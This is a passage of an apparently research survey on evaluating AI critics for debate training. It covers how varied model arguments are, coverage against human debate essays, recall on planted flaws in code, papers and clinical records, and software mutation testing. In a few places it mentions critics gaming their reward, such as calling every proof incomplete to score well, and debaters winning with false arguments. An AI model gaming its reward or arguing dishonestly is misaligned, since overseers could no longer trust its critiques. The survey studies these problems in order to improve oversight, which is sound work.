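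*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) stored varied correct database queries from the original model and kept training on them during reinforcement learning. A fixed program counted strategies by analyzing each query's structure, so the count didn't depend on a judge that the model could persuade. The method solved 74.8% of questions within 128 attempts, compared with 73.7% for the closest competitor, but it produced 9.1 correct strategies per question, compared with 6.2. It kept about 60% of the original model's strategies, while the other methods, including one that rewards semantic variety, kept 30% to 39%.

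For debate training, storing verified refutations and practising them looks more promising than rewarding the critic based on a cluster count. It might also help keep players from losing the ability to expose lies. Whichever method developers choose, they should use a judge that took no part in training to count the results.

### When more approaches help

Varying the approach has practical value. Lee and colleagues prompted models with one, two or four valid approaches while keeping the total number of attempts fixed. With 16 attempts, using four approaches instead of one raised majority-vote accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 45.0% to 57.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 65.2% to 71.6% for GPT-4o mini. The chance that at least one attempt was right rose by about 5 to 8 percentage points. This second measure is more relevant to a critic, which needs only one good refutation.

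But the model has to be able to carry out the approaches. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one model on solutions with three different approaches and another on solutions that presented one approach in three formats. The first model scored 11.7 points higher on problems where it could use the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where alternatives existed but it could not carry them out, it scored 3.5 points higher, and the true difference could be zero. A critic may similarly name a promising line of attack and then fail to work out the counterexample.

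All these approach counts cover only correct solutions, which an answer key can identify. Most critiques have no such key, and *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) warns that superficially varied, unhelpful answers can easily inflate a raw count of clusters.

A small result on critiques suggests that this matters, because more disagreement did not mean that more errors were found. In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model generated critiques of its own reasoning. It found the first wrong step 58% of the time with one critic and 74% with two. A third critic raised disagreement from 41.3% to 68%, but success fell to 69%, and many of the critiques were contradictory or unproductive. Adding a critic can't by itself make the others miss an error, so the drop must come from different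 critiques or from chance.

Lee and colleagues ran their training experiments on small models. Larger models may keep more approaches, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee that they do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from early 2026 on 80 competition problems for which people had published 217 distinct strategies. The models solved 95% to 100% of the problems, but when asked for several strategies, each model produced between 110 and 184 valid ones. On a subset of 20 problems, the strongest model found 39 of the 55 human strategies after three runs, with smaller gains from each successive run. Together, the models also found 50 valid strategies missing from the human list.

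## Public debates: varied arguments against arguments people actually made

Unlike competition problems, questions of public policy have no answer key, but for many of them there is a record of what people argued. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used such records to compare essays by language models with essays by people on the same questions. It measured how varied the essays were and counted how many of the human arguments the models also made.

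The human essays came from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which invited writers answered one question in about 350 words, and 61 in *Boston Review*, a magazine that publishes longer replies to a lead essay. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7) answered the same questions without web search. Under the plain prompt, a model saw only the question and wrote one essay at a time. Under the diversity prompt, it wrote as many essays as the debate had human writers, all in one response, and was told to vary the position, central claim and supporting arguments as much as possible.

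### From essays to matching arguments

A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument in one sentence, along with a list of its supporting arguments. One of the researchers checked the results for 30 human essays and found no errors or important omissions.

The same model then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labeled each pair "equivalent", "strong overlap", "weak overlap" or "different". The first two labels count as a match. For example, two essays arguing for scooters to be parked in marked areas match even if one adds fines for offenders and the other adds a map of free spaces. Two essays arguing for fewer cars on Main Street don't match if one proposes bike lanes and the other proposes higher parking fees. Opposing positions never match, so this method is meant to separate arguments that embeddings often fail to distinguish.

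Two researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. The judge agreed with each of them 93% of the time on whether a pair matched, and they agreed with each other 90% of the time. Agreement on the exact label was lower. The judge agreed with one researcher 69% of the time and with the other 63%, and the researchers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The judge seems about as reliable as a careful reader at deciding whether a pair matches, which is what matters here, though 100 pairs is a small test.

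Matching is not transitive. Among supporting arguments, when A matched B and B matched C, A matched C only 64% of the time. The chaining problem from the median example is therefore common in practice.

### The unique rate

An argument is unique if no other argument in its group matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated the share of unique arguments to expect in a random sample of fixed size $m$. If a group has $n$ arguments and argument $i$ matches $d_i$ of the others, the unique rate is

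$$U_m = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n}{n}, \qquad p_i = \binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{n-1}{m-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that, when argument $i$ is in the sample, none of the other $m-1$ arguments matches it.

Suppose six people answer a question. Three make the same argument and the other three each make one of their own, so half the arguments in the full group are unique. Now take samples of three. The three one-off arguments are unique in any sample. Each of the repeated arguments has five possible companions, three of which don't match it, so the chance that two random companions both fail to match is $\binom{3}{2}/\binom{5}{2} = 0.3$. The unique rate is therefore

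$$U_3 = \frac{3 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.3}{6} = 0.65$$

The essays are the same, but the rate has gone from 0.50 to 0.65 because the sample is smaller.

Samples of equal size can still mislead. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the variety of claims that models make about a topic, points out that a sample may capture nearly all of a narrow model's claims but only a fraction of a broader model's, which makes the narrow model look better than it should. The study corrects for this by estimating how complete each sample is and cutting them all down to the same level of completeness.

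Like the earlier text measures, the unique rate doesn't measure whether an argument is right. Among the three critics of the median function, with samples of three, Critic B has the highest rate, 1, even though it found no real flaw. The rate is 0.6 for Critic C and 0 for Critic A.

### More variety, little more coverage

Under the plain prompt, the models mostly made the same main arguments as one another. In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. The *Boston Review* figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to make everything sterile. Only two of the nine human writers argued this.

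The 3.4% figure measures how much models from different companies agree, because Kim and colleagues picked one representative main argument for each of the five models and compared them. It is weak evidence about how much one model's attempts vary, which matters more for a critic in training.

The diversity prompt tests variety within a single model. The unique rates were 45% for GPT, 53% for Minimax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. The comparable human rate, which counts every writer in each debate, was 62%, so Gemini was far more varied than the people by this measure.

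Kim and colleagues then measured recovery, which is cluster coverage measured against the human main arguments. Recovery ranged only from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini, while the unique rate varied by 37 percentage points across the five models. GPT had the lowest unique rate but recovered at least as much as Claude.

Much of the extra variety matched nothing the human writers had argued. Depending on the model, only 48% to 60% of the main arguments written under the diversity prompt matched a human one. Someone who tracked only the unique rate would have concluded that Gemini had searched much more widely than the other models. It may have, but hardly any of that wider search shows up in the arguments people actually made.

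Supporting arguments are probably more like refutations than main arguments are, because a critic usually attacks one step of an answer. Kim and colleagues compared supporting arguments in 16 debates where people and all five models had reached the same main argument. The unique rate was 41.0% for people, 9.1% for models under the plain prompt and 22.9% under the diversity prompt. These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. If only equivalent arguments count, the rate rises to 94.9% for people and 60.6% for models under the plain prompt, but the gap between them hardly changes.

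The researchers also gave the models a particular writer's main argument, background and tone, to see whether they would come up with that writer's reasons. Overlap between the human and model supporting arguments was 42.9%, compared with 43.8% under the plain prompt.

### Common and rare arguments

Pooling the essays of all five models raised recovery to 73.9% of human clusters. The pool recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer made. These figures imply that about four in five clusters came from a single writer, and that these clusters account for almost everything the models missed. The matching method may explain part of the gap, since a cluster with several members has more essays to match.

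The models also tended to miss the same arguments. On average, 2.45 of the five models (49%) recovered a given human cluster. If every cluster were equally hard and the models' misses were independent, all five would miss about 3% of clusters ($0.51^5$). All five actually missed 26%. This suggests that adding critics from other companies could help debate training less than the critics' individual recovery rates would imply.

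The arguments the models missed were often narrow and practical. In a debate on overcrowded national parks, one writer proposed raising entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance, but none of the models did. Recovery was also lower on open-ended questions (69.7%) than on yes-or-no questions (79.0%).

A model that wrote about as many essays as the human writers recovered half the clusters of human arguments, and people might not do better. Only 38% of the writers' arguments had a match from anyone else in the same debate (a human unique rate of 62%). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts arguments and the other counts clusters, and because editors probably invited writers who disagreed. Still, a handful of essays clearly shouldn't be expected to recover every human argument.

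It is less clear how much the rare arguments matter. *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020) matched a large set of arguments to short lists of key points written by people who had not seen the arguments. The key points covered 72.5% of the arguments, and the rest tended to be shorter and of lower quality. This is some reason to think a critic loses little by missing the rare arguments.

Refutations may be different, because a single overlooked fact can settle a question. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses tasks like this, where each participant holds one fact that nobody else has and the group needs all of them to identify the right answer. In debate training, a critic will probably find the obvious flaws early, and the proposer will learn to avoid them, so the flaws that remain late in training are likely to be ones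 that few critics would notice.

### What human arguments can and cannot stand in for

A human reference set provides the denominator that self-BLEU, embedding spread and the unique rate all lack, without relying on the model under test. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) define coverage as the share of all valid answers that a model provides. They note that listing every valid answer is often infeasible, so evaluators have to use a proxy. The public debates provide only a proxy, because their list of arguments is incomplete and nobody checked that the arguments are valid.

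One debate asked whether restaurants should put salt shakers on their tables. Three of the five models argued for removing them to reduce how much sodium people eat, but none of the six human writers did. The argument is reasonable, perhaps better than some the writers made, but it does not increase coverage.

The same debate shows why coverage doesn't measure validity. Some writers argued that diners should be able to season their own food, others that seasoning is the chef's job. A model would have to argue both to get full coverage, although the two conclusions conflict. Kim and colleagues say they measured neither the quality nor the accuracy of arguments, and nobody scored whether any argument should change a reader's verdict. We therefore can't tell from recovery whether a model found the decisive considerations or only the familiar ones.

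Peer review provides some of the missing ratings. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI models wrote the rest. About 26% of the AI criticisms were unlike anything a human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that resembled a human one. They were slightly less likely to rate the unmatched criticisms as highly significant. An evaluator who rejected every AI criticism without a human match would therefore have rejected mostly correct ones.

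The same study distinguishes between raising a topic and making a point about it. The table gives the share of one human reviewer's criticisms that other reviewers covered.

| Compared with | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

Measured by topic, three AI reviewers covered most of what the human reviewer had looked at. Measured by substance, they covered less than half.

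Measurements of coverage also need to control for the number of arguments raised. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 covered 52% of the pooled human criticisms of papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of the others' criticisms. But across the study, GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for people. When the researchers held the number of concerns equal, GPT-5's lead mostly disappeared.

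GPT-5 also covered serious concerns much more often than minor ones. It covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of those classed as minor. A single coverage figure would have hidden this difference, and the figure for essential concerns matters most for a critic. But an essential concern about a paper does not necessarily refute it, and Fichtl and colleagues call agreement with human reviewers an "imperfect gold standard".

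### Prompted essays and trained critics

All the essays in *Argument Collapse* came from prompting models that had no opponent and no reward that depended on their arguments. The study is therefore evidence about how the measures behave, not about what debate training does to a critic. Older debates may also have been in the models' training data, which could inflate recovery.

In a further experiment, Kim, Chang and colleagues gave six automatic evaluators pairs of essays from the same debate, one making an argument that others shared and one making a unique argument. Some of the evaluators were reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training. When people had written the essays, the shared argument won in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator, though the lowest figure could be due to chance. Common arguments may be better on average, which would partly justify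 the preference. But if a debate judge has the same preference, training would push the critic towards familiar objections even when it had found a correct but rare one.

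## Planted flaws in code, reasoning and scientific papers

In the public debates, nobody scored whether an argument should change a reader's mind. Evaluators can avoid this problem by planting a decisive flaw in an answer and checking whether the critic finds it.

### How planting works

Suppose an evaluator takes a correct median function and removes the step that handles lists of even length. The evaluator runs the code to confirm that it now fails, then records the flaw. The critic writes several critiques without seeing the record. A critique counts as a hit only if it identifies the mishandling of even-length lists. Programmers check their tests in much the same way, by adding faults to code on purpose and seeing whether the tests catch them.

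A rejection alone can't count as finding the flaw. If it did, the critic that learned to call every proof incomplete would have scored well without finding anything. Correct verdicts with bad reasons are common. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected arguments by GPT-4 that reached the correct verdict on solutions to 648 programming problems, and programmers found something wrong with 323 of these arguments. Some of the faults may have been minor, but an evaluator who looked only at verdicts would have given all 648 full credit.

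### Bugs inserted by contractors

The best-known use of planted flaws to train and test a critic is from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. No proposer replied to the critiques, and the reward came from a model that predicted how contractors would rate each one, so this wasn't debate training.

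Most of the training data came from a process called tampering. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They ran an existing critic on the edited code to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement, but the researchers say that collecting bugs this way made them noticeably subtler.

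If the critic catches a bug with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the bug passes the check with probability $1 - p^3$. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches nine times out of ten still passes 27% of the time. The check therefore mostly removes bugs that the critic catches almost every time.

Contractors then compared critiques of the edited code and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each included the inserted bug. They agreed with one another more on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. This is an advantage of planting flaws, since a written description of the flaw gives raters something definite to look for.

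CriticGPT and a ChatGPT critic without CriticGPT's extra training both caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimate that a larger model without the extra training would need about 30 times as much computing power for pretraining to match CriticGPT's recall.

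They also tested the critics on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself and a contractor had already caught during ordinary rating. These were less severe on average and easier for people to find, which isn't surprising because a bug could enter this set only if someone had found it. We can't learn much from either set about the natural errors that people overlook, which matter most for debate training.

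### Recall and invented problems

A critic can raise its recall by reporting more problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the bug, and that models that more often reported nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. This held for both inserted and natural bugs.

They used a search procedure to control the trade-off. It generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

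$$\text{score}(c) = R(c) + \lambda\,h(c)$$

where $R(c)$ is the reward model's rating of critique $c$, $h(c)$ is the number of passages it highlights, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the researchers choose. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false complaints. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

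McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between finding flaws and avoiding false complaints is best for training. In a debate, the best balance would depend partly on how much each false complaint reduces the judge's trust in the critic. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many claims the critic made.

### Rejecting an answer and naming its flaw

CriticGPT's test data covered only code, and OpenAI didn't release it. Recchia and colleagues built five public datasets in which experts had checked the solutions and recorded what was wrong with the flawed ones. They argue that debate researchers especially need such data. If judges become less accurate as questions get harder, they may just find the arguments harder to follow, or debaters may be winning more often with false arguments. The second would be much worse, because training would then reward dishonesty.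 Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know the real flaws.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version of the paper, tested newer models on the same data. The table's last column gives the highest share of flaws that any model identified correctly.

| Dataset | Subject | Origin of the flaws | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | 80% |
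| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | Models' mistakes while arguing for assigned answers | 82% to 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced science | Misleading solutions drafted by GPT-4, mostly revised by experts | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science and finance | Errors inserted by GPT-4 and checked by the researchers | 87% |
| Python650 | Competition programming | GPT-4's wrong arguments about correct and deliberately broken code | 77% |

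The rates for natural and planted flaws overlap, but this is weak evidence about which are harder to find, because the subjects and the rules for counting a flaw as found differ. For the science and mathematics solutions, a model had to find the first wrong step, while for the medical questions its explanation had to match a clinician's.

Models that are equally good at rejecting flawed solutions can differ in how well they explain what is wrong. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at identifying the error. Critics can also find flaws that classifiers miss. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54%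 of the time.

The hardest test used arguments that reached the correct verdict but misidentified the bug. The best model correctly explained the flaw in these arguments 40% of the time. The human baseline was 26%, so part of the difficulty is probably that experts describe such flaws differently. These arguments resemble those of a critic that wins for a bad reason, and evaluators of debate training would need to spot them reliably to keep their hit counts accurate.

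### Errors in scientific papers

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, automated the planting of flaws in whole research papers. They started with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. Working separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 listed each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermined it.

Most of the planted errors were too easy to find, so Xi and colleagues had each model discard those it judged obvious. They then gave the model the altered paper, told it that someone had broken a claim, and discarded the error if the model found it. About 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT 5's remained. After dropping papers that would not compile and keeping one error per paper, they had 713 paper-error pairs.

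Five models then read the altered papers and returned up to ten suspicious passages each, ranked by importance.

| Model searching | One guess | Ten guesses | Ten guesses, Gemini's errors | Ten guesses, GPT 5's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 15.5% |
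| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% | 23.4% | 13.6% |

These were leading models in late 2025, and current ones would probably do better. DeepSeek is far ahead of Grok with ten guesses but behind it with one. DeepSeek usually returned about nine passages and Grok about five, so some of DeepSeek's lead comes from guessing more. The one-guess column is closer to the task of a critic that has to name a single decisive error, as in the DeepMind experiments.

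Every model found fewer of GPT 5's errors than of Gemini's. Xi and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an error within ten guesses were about 39% lower for GPT 5's errors than for Gemini's, after adjusting for which model was searching and excluding cases where a model searched for its own errors. GPT 5 may write subtler errors, but it also discarded far more of the easy ones, and the researchers say they can't separate these explanations.

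Filtering can change recall a lot even when the critic stays the same. Suppose a critic has a 90% chance of catching each flaw in one half of the planted set and a 10% chance for each flaw in the other half, so its average recall is 50%. If the evaluator discards every flaw the critic catches in one attempt, most of the remaining flaws are hard ones, and recall on them is only 18%. With OpenAI's one-in-three rule it would be 27%. So the 39.1% is a score on errors that one strong model had already missed, and we can't read it as the share of all such errors that GPT 5 would find.

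Xi and colleagues also had people check the automated steps. Annotators judged 110 of 118 inserted errors to be valid scientific errors, and the automatic scoring agreed closely with the annotators on whether a model had found the error. But a model only has to return a passage affected by the error, not explain what is wrong, so it could get credit for flagging the right passage for a bad reason. The scoring also doesn't assess the other passages a model returned, which may include invented problems or real errors that were already in the original paper.

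### Does planted recall predict real discovery?

The most direct comparison comes from a system that answers questions about databases. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited this system, which is their own company's product. It writes a database query, turns the result into a written answer, and withholds the answer if a series of checks gives it a low score. Some checks are ordinary programs, and others use a language model as judge.

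They took answers labelled correct and planted eight kinds of error in them, 60 of each. The system stopped every error of the four kinds meant for the programmed checks, such as a query that names a nonexistent table, and 70% to 90% of the four kinds meant for the judge. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers it had actually produced on the same set of questions.

Even that figure overstates the system's performance, because the system also withheld many correct answers. The table compares the share of flawed answers withheld with the share of correct answers withheld. For the planted errors, the correct answers are the unaltered versions of the flawed ones.

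| Type of error | Flawed answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time window | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48 points |
| Planted: changed intent | 75.0% | 33.3% | 42 points |
| Planted: wrong aggregate, such as a sum for an average | 75.0% | 38.3% | 37 points |
| Planted: partial answer | 70.0% | 33.3% | 37 points |
| Real errors | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8 points |

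The system's raw recall is about twice as high on planted errors as on real ones. After subtracting the rate at which it withholds correct answers, its score is about five times as high on planted errors.

This gap has several plausible causes. The planted errors were the kinds that the checks target, but the model seldom made some of them itself. It rarely invented tables, for example, so catching every planted one was of little use. The planted errors also started from questions that the system had answered correctly, which were presumably easier than the ones it got wrong.

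Labelling errors could also explain some of the gap, since a language model decided which answers were wrong. When Venkat and Anjali regraded the answers with a more lenient version of the grader, 114 moved from wrong to right and 18 moved the other way. Still, in two further runs with the lenient grader, the system withheld wrong answers only about 6 percentage points more often than correct ones.

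Some of the successes on planted errors also happened for the wrong reason. The system withheld 70% of the partial answers, but the check for missing parts flagged only 55% of them. By contrast, the judge raised an issue with 58 of the 60 answers with wrong aggregates, but 11 of those still got through because the rest of the score was high enough.

This was one database product, not a critic trained by debate, so the size of the gap may not carry over. CriticGPT is closer to debate training, and some of its results are also discouraging. Without the search procedure, the trained critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This is a concern for the reward test, because a critic trained mainly on planted flaws may stop looking for other kinds. In another experiment, an early critic didn't significantly help contractors choose between a passing and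 a failing solution to a hard programming problem, because it couldn't spot the bugs in the failing solutions.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, found a similar contrast with a much stronger model. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, and had GPT-6 Astra audit every copy three times by querying the copy's predictions. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. Yet 60% of its checkable problem reports, across flawed and clean models, failed a check the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described effects that were real but small. About 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model.

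GPT-6 Astra also listed unexpected relationships it saw in the clean models. Only 11% of these relationships held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Finding new medical relationships is a different task from finding faults, so this doesn't show that the audit missed real flaws. But someone who saw only the 96% recall could easily expect too much of the model's other findings.

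### Evidence that planted recall carries over

McAleese and colleagues found more encouraging results when they compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training on ordinary data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT caught more and made fewer false complaints, although most of its training data contained inserted bugs. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to an automated evaluation.

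CriticGPT also found problems that nobody had planted and that a first reviewer had missed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers working without a critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The 18-point difference probably overstates the effect, because persuasive critiques may have swayed some contractors and the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. The result is still the best evidence here that a critic trained on planted flaws can find real ones that people overlook.

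In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to write peer reviews, without rewarding it for finding planted errors. Its reviews scored higher for quality, on average, than those of any system they compared it with. In a separate set of altered papers, it found 27% of the logical errors, and the next best system found 21%. This is weaker evidence, because the quality scores reflect how specific and well supported the reviews seem, rather than how many real flaws they identify.

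The evidence suggests that recall on planted flaws can help show which of two critics is better, at least when the planted flaws resemble real ones. It is a poor guide to the share of real flaws a critic finds. A plot by McAleese and colleagues comes closest to testing the ranking directly, by comparing a few related critics on inserted and natural bugs. Adding search generally improved critics on both, but CriticGPT without search did relatively better on the inserted bugs. A proper test would need many unrelated critics and a large set of natural flaws that experts had found without the critics' help.

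### Making planted recall more informative

Critics should not have seen the test flaws, or many others like them, during training. Xi and colleagues used papers first posted after January 2025 to reduce the chance that models already knew the originals, and their automated process can add new papers as models improve. Even a critic that hasn't seen the test flaws can learn the habits of whoever planted them. A simple safeguard is to train on flaws from one source and test on flaws from another, such as a different model or group of experts. McAleese and colleagues trained small models to tell tampered code from the original, and the models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace.

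Difficulty matters too, because flaws that every critic finds, or that none finds, can't distinguish between critics. Nearly all the flaws that Liu and Yang planted were too easy in this way. A short program written for the purpose found all 24, and GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest of the eight reversed risk factors. An evaluator could plant the same flaw at several sizes and record how recall falls as the flaw gets smaller. That would be more useful than a single score, and it would still show improvement long after the critic had learned to find the obvious version.

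Planted flaws also differ in how much they should affect the verdict. In Modified TheoremQA, four of the altered solutions still reached the correct final answer by coincidence. Each contained a real error, but it shouldn't change the verdict of a judge who rules only on the answer. Evaluators can account for this by weighting each flaw:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

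Here $h_i$ is 1 if the critic identifies flaw $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is how much the flaw should sway a judge who understands it. Suppose an evaluator plants two decisive flaws, each with a weight of 1, and eight that don't affect the answer, each with a weight of 0. A critic that finds only those eight has an ordinary recall of 80% but a weighted recall of zero. Running tests can provide the weights for code, but someone has to judge them for an essay or a scientific paper.

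Clean controls are answers with no planted flaw, and a study of simulated medical agents shows why they matter. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working with patient files and planted one error in each copy, such as a tenfold overdose. Six language models then judged the originals and the copies separately. For $n$ pairs, Ghafouri measured

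$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

where $b_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the judge flagged only the flawed copy and $b_{01}$ the number in which it flagged only the original. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall but a $\Delta$ of zero.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left it unchanged, because they saw the same text as in the correct versions. $\Delta$ for these errors was about zero. The judges flagged 89% of the errors in the most dangerous category, none of which changed the answer, but they also flagged 56% of all correct records. When they saw the full record, $\Delta$ for errors that left the answer unchanged was about 0.8, and they flagged only 6% to 8% of correct records.

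Ghafouri also included 60 records with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges weren't reacting to just any change. A debate evaluator could do the same with reworded proofs or renamed variables. But an answer that looks clean may contain a real flaw that nobody has noticed, as the supposedly flawless ChatGPT examples did, so someone should check a sample of the critic's apparent false alarms before counting them all as mistakes.

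Finally, evaluations should report recall separately for each type of flaw. An average over all of Venkat and Anjali's planted errors would combine four kinds that the system always stopped with four that it often let through, so the result would depend on how many of each they had planted. Each type needs a fair number of flaws, because even with 60 flaws and a recall of 75%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The breakdown still covers only the types that someone thought to plant, so Venkat and Anjali recommend also reporting the detection rate for real errors.

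## Software testing: coverage, seeded faults and faults nobody has found

Programmers who test software have much the same problem as anyone evaluating a critic. They want to know what share of a program's faults their tests would catch, but nobody has a full list of the faults. For decades they have relied on proxies, such as how much of the program the tests run or how many planted faults the tests catch. Researchers can check these proxies against collections of hundreds of real faults that developers later found and fixed, but debate training has no comparable collection.

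### Coverage and mutants

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during testing. Statement coverage counts instructions, and decision coverage counts the branches where the program can go one way or another. Tests can easily reach high coverage without finding any faults. For example, a single test of the faulty median function on the list 1, 2, 3 runs both lines of its body and correctly returns 2. Statement coverage is 100%, but the test finds none of the three decisive flaws. The nearest equivalent of coverage for a critic is the share of steps in an answer that its critiques mention.

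Mutation testing is closer to planted-flaw recall. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted statement. A set of tests detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants detected. For example, if the tool deletes the line that sorts the list in a correct median function, a test on 1, 2, 3 still passes and misses the mutant, but a test on 3, 1, 2 fails and detects it.

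### Coverage with the number of tests held fixed

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs with up to 724,000 lines of code. They built 31,000 test suites (sets of tests) by drawing at random from the developers' tests. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of each size, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where the program had enough. They measured effectiveness by mutation score, so the study compares coverage with the detection of artificial faults.

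Across suites of all sizes, coverage correlated strongly with the mutation score. For statement coverage, the rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two always ranked suites in the same order. But a suite with more tests usually runs more code and also detects more mutants. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower, typically low or moderate. For Joda-Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative.

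Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of mutants each suite detected among those on lines it ran, which they describe as a measure of depth. For one database program, this share had a correlation of −0.35 with coverage, because suites that ran more code checked it less thoroughly. A critic could similarly mention every step of a proof without examining any closely.

Stricter kinds of coverage didn't help. The three kinds that Inozemtseva and Holmes measured ranked test suites in almost the same order, so agreement between them added little evidence. They recommend using coverage to find parts of a program that need more testing, but not as a target. The same advice seems right for critics. If no critique mentions the fourth step of a proof, the search has a gap, but a critic that mentions every step may still have missed the error.

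### Mutants and real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests before and after someone added or strengthened a test that exposed it. This comparison closely resembles the new-flaw test, except that the discoveries are real.

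Across 480 such comparisons, statement coverage rose in 46% and the mutation score rose in 75%. So in more than half the cases, the test that exposed a real fault ran no line that the older tests had missed. Coverage had little room to rise because the older tests already covered most of the relevant code. But a critic late in training could easily be in the same position, having already attacked every step of an answer without finding the decisive flaw.

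The mutation score did better, though it often increased very little. When coverage stayed the same, a test that exposed a real fault detected only two more mutants on average, and 40% of these tests detected no additional mutants.

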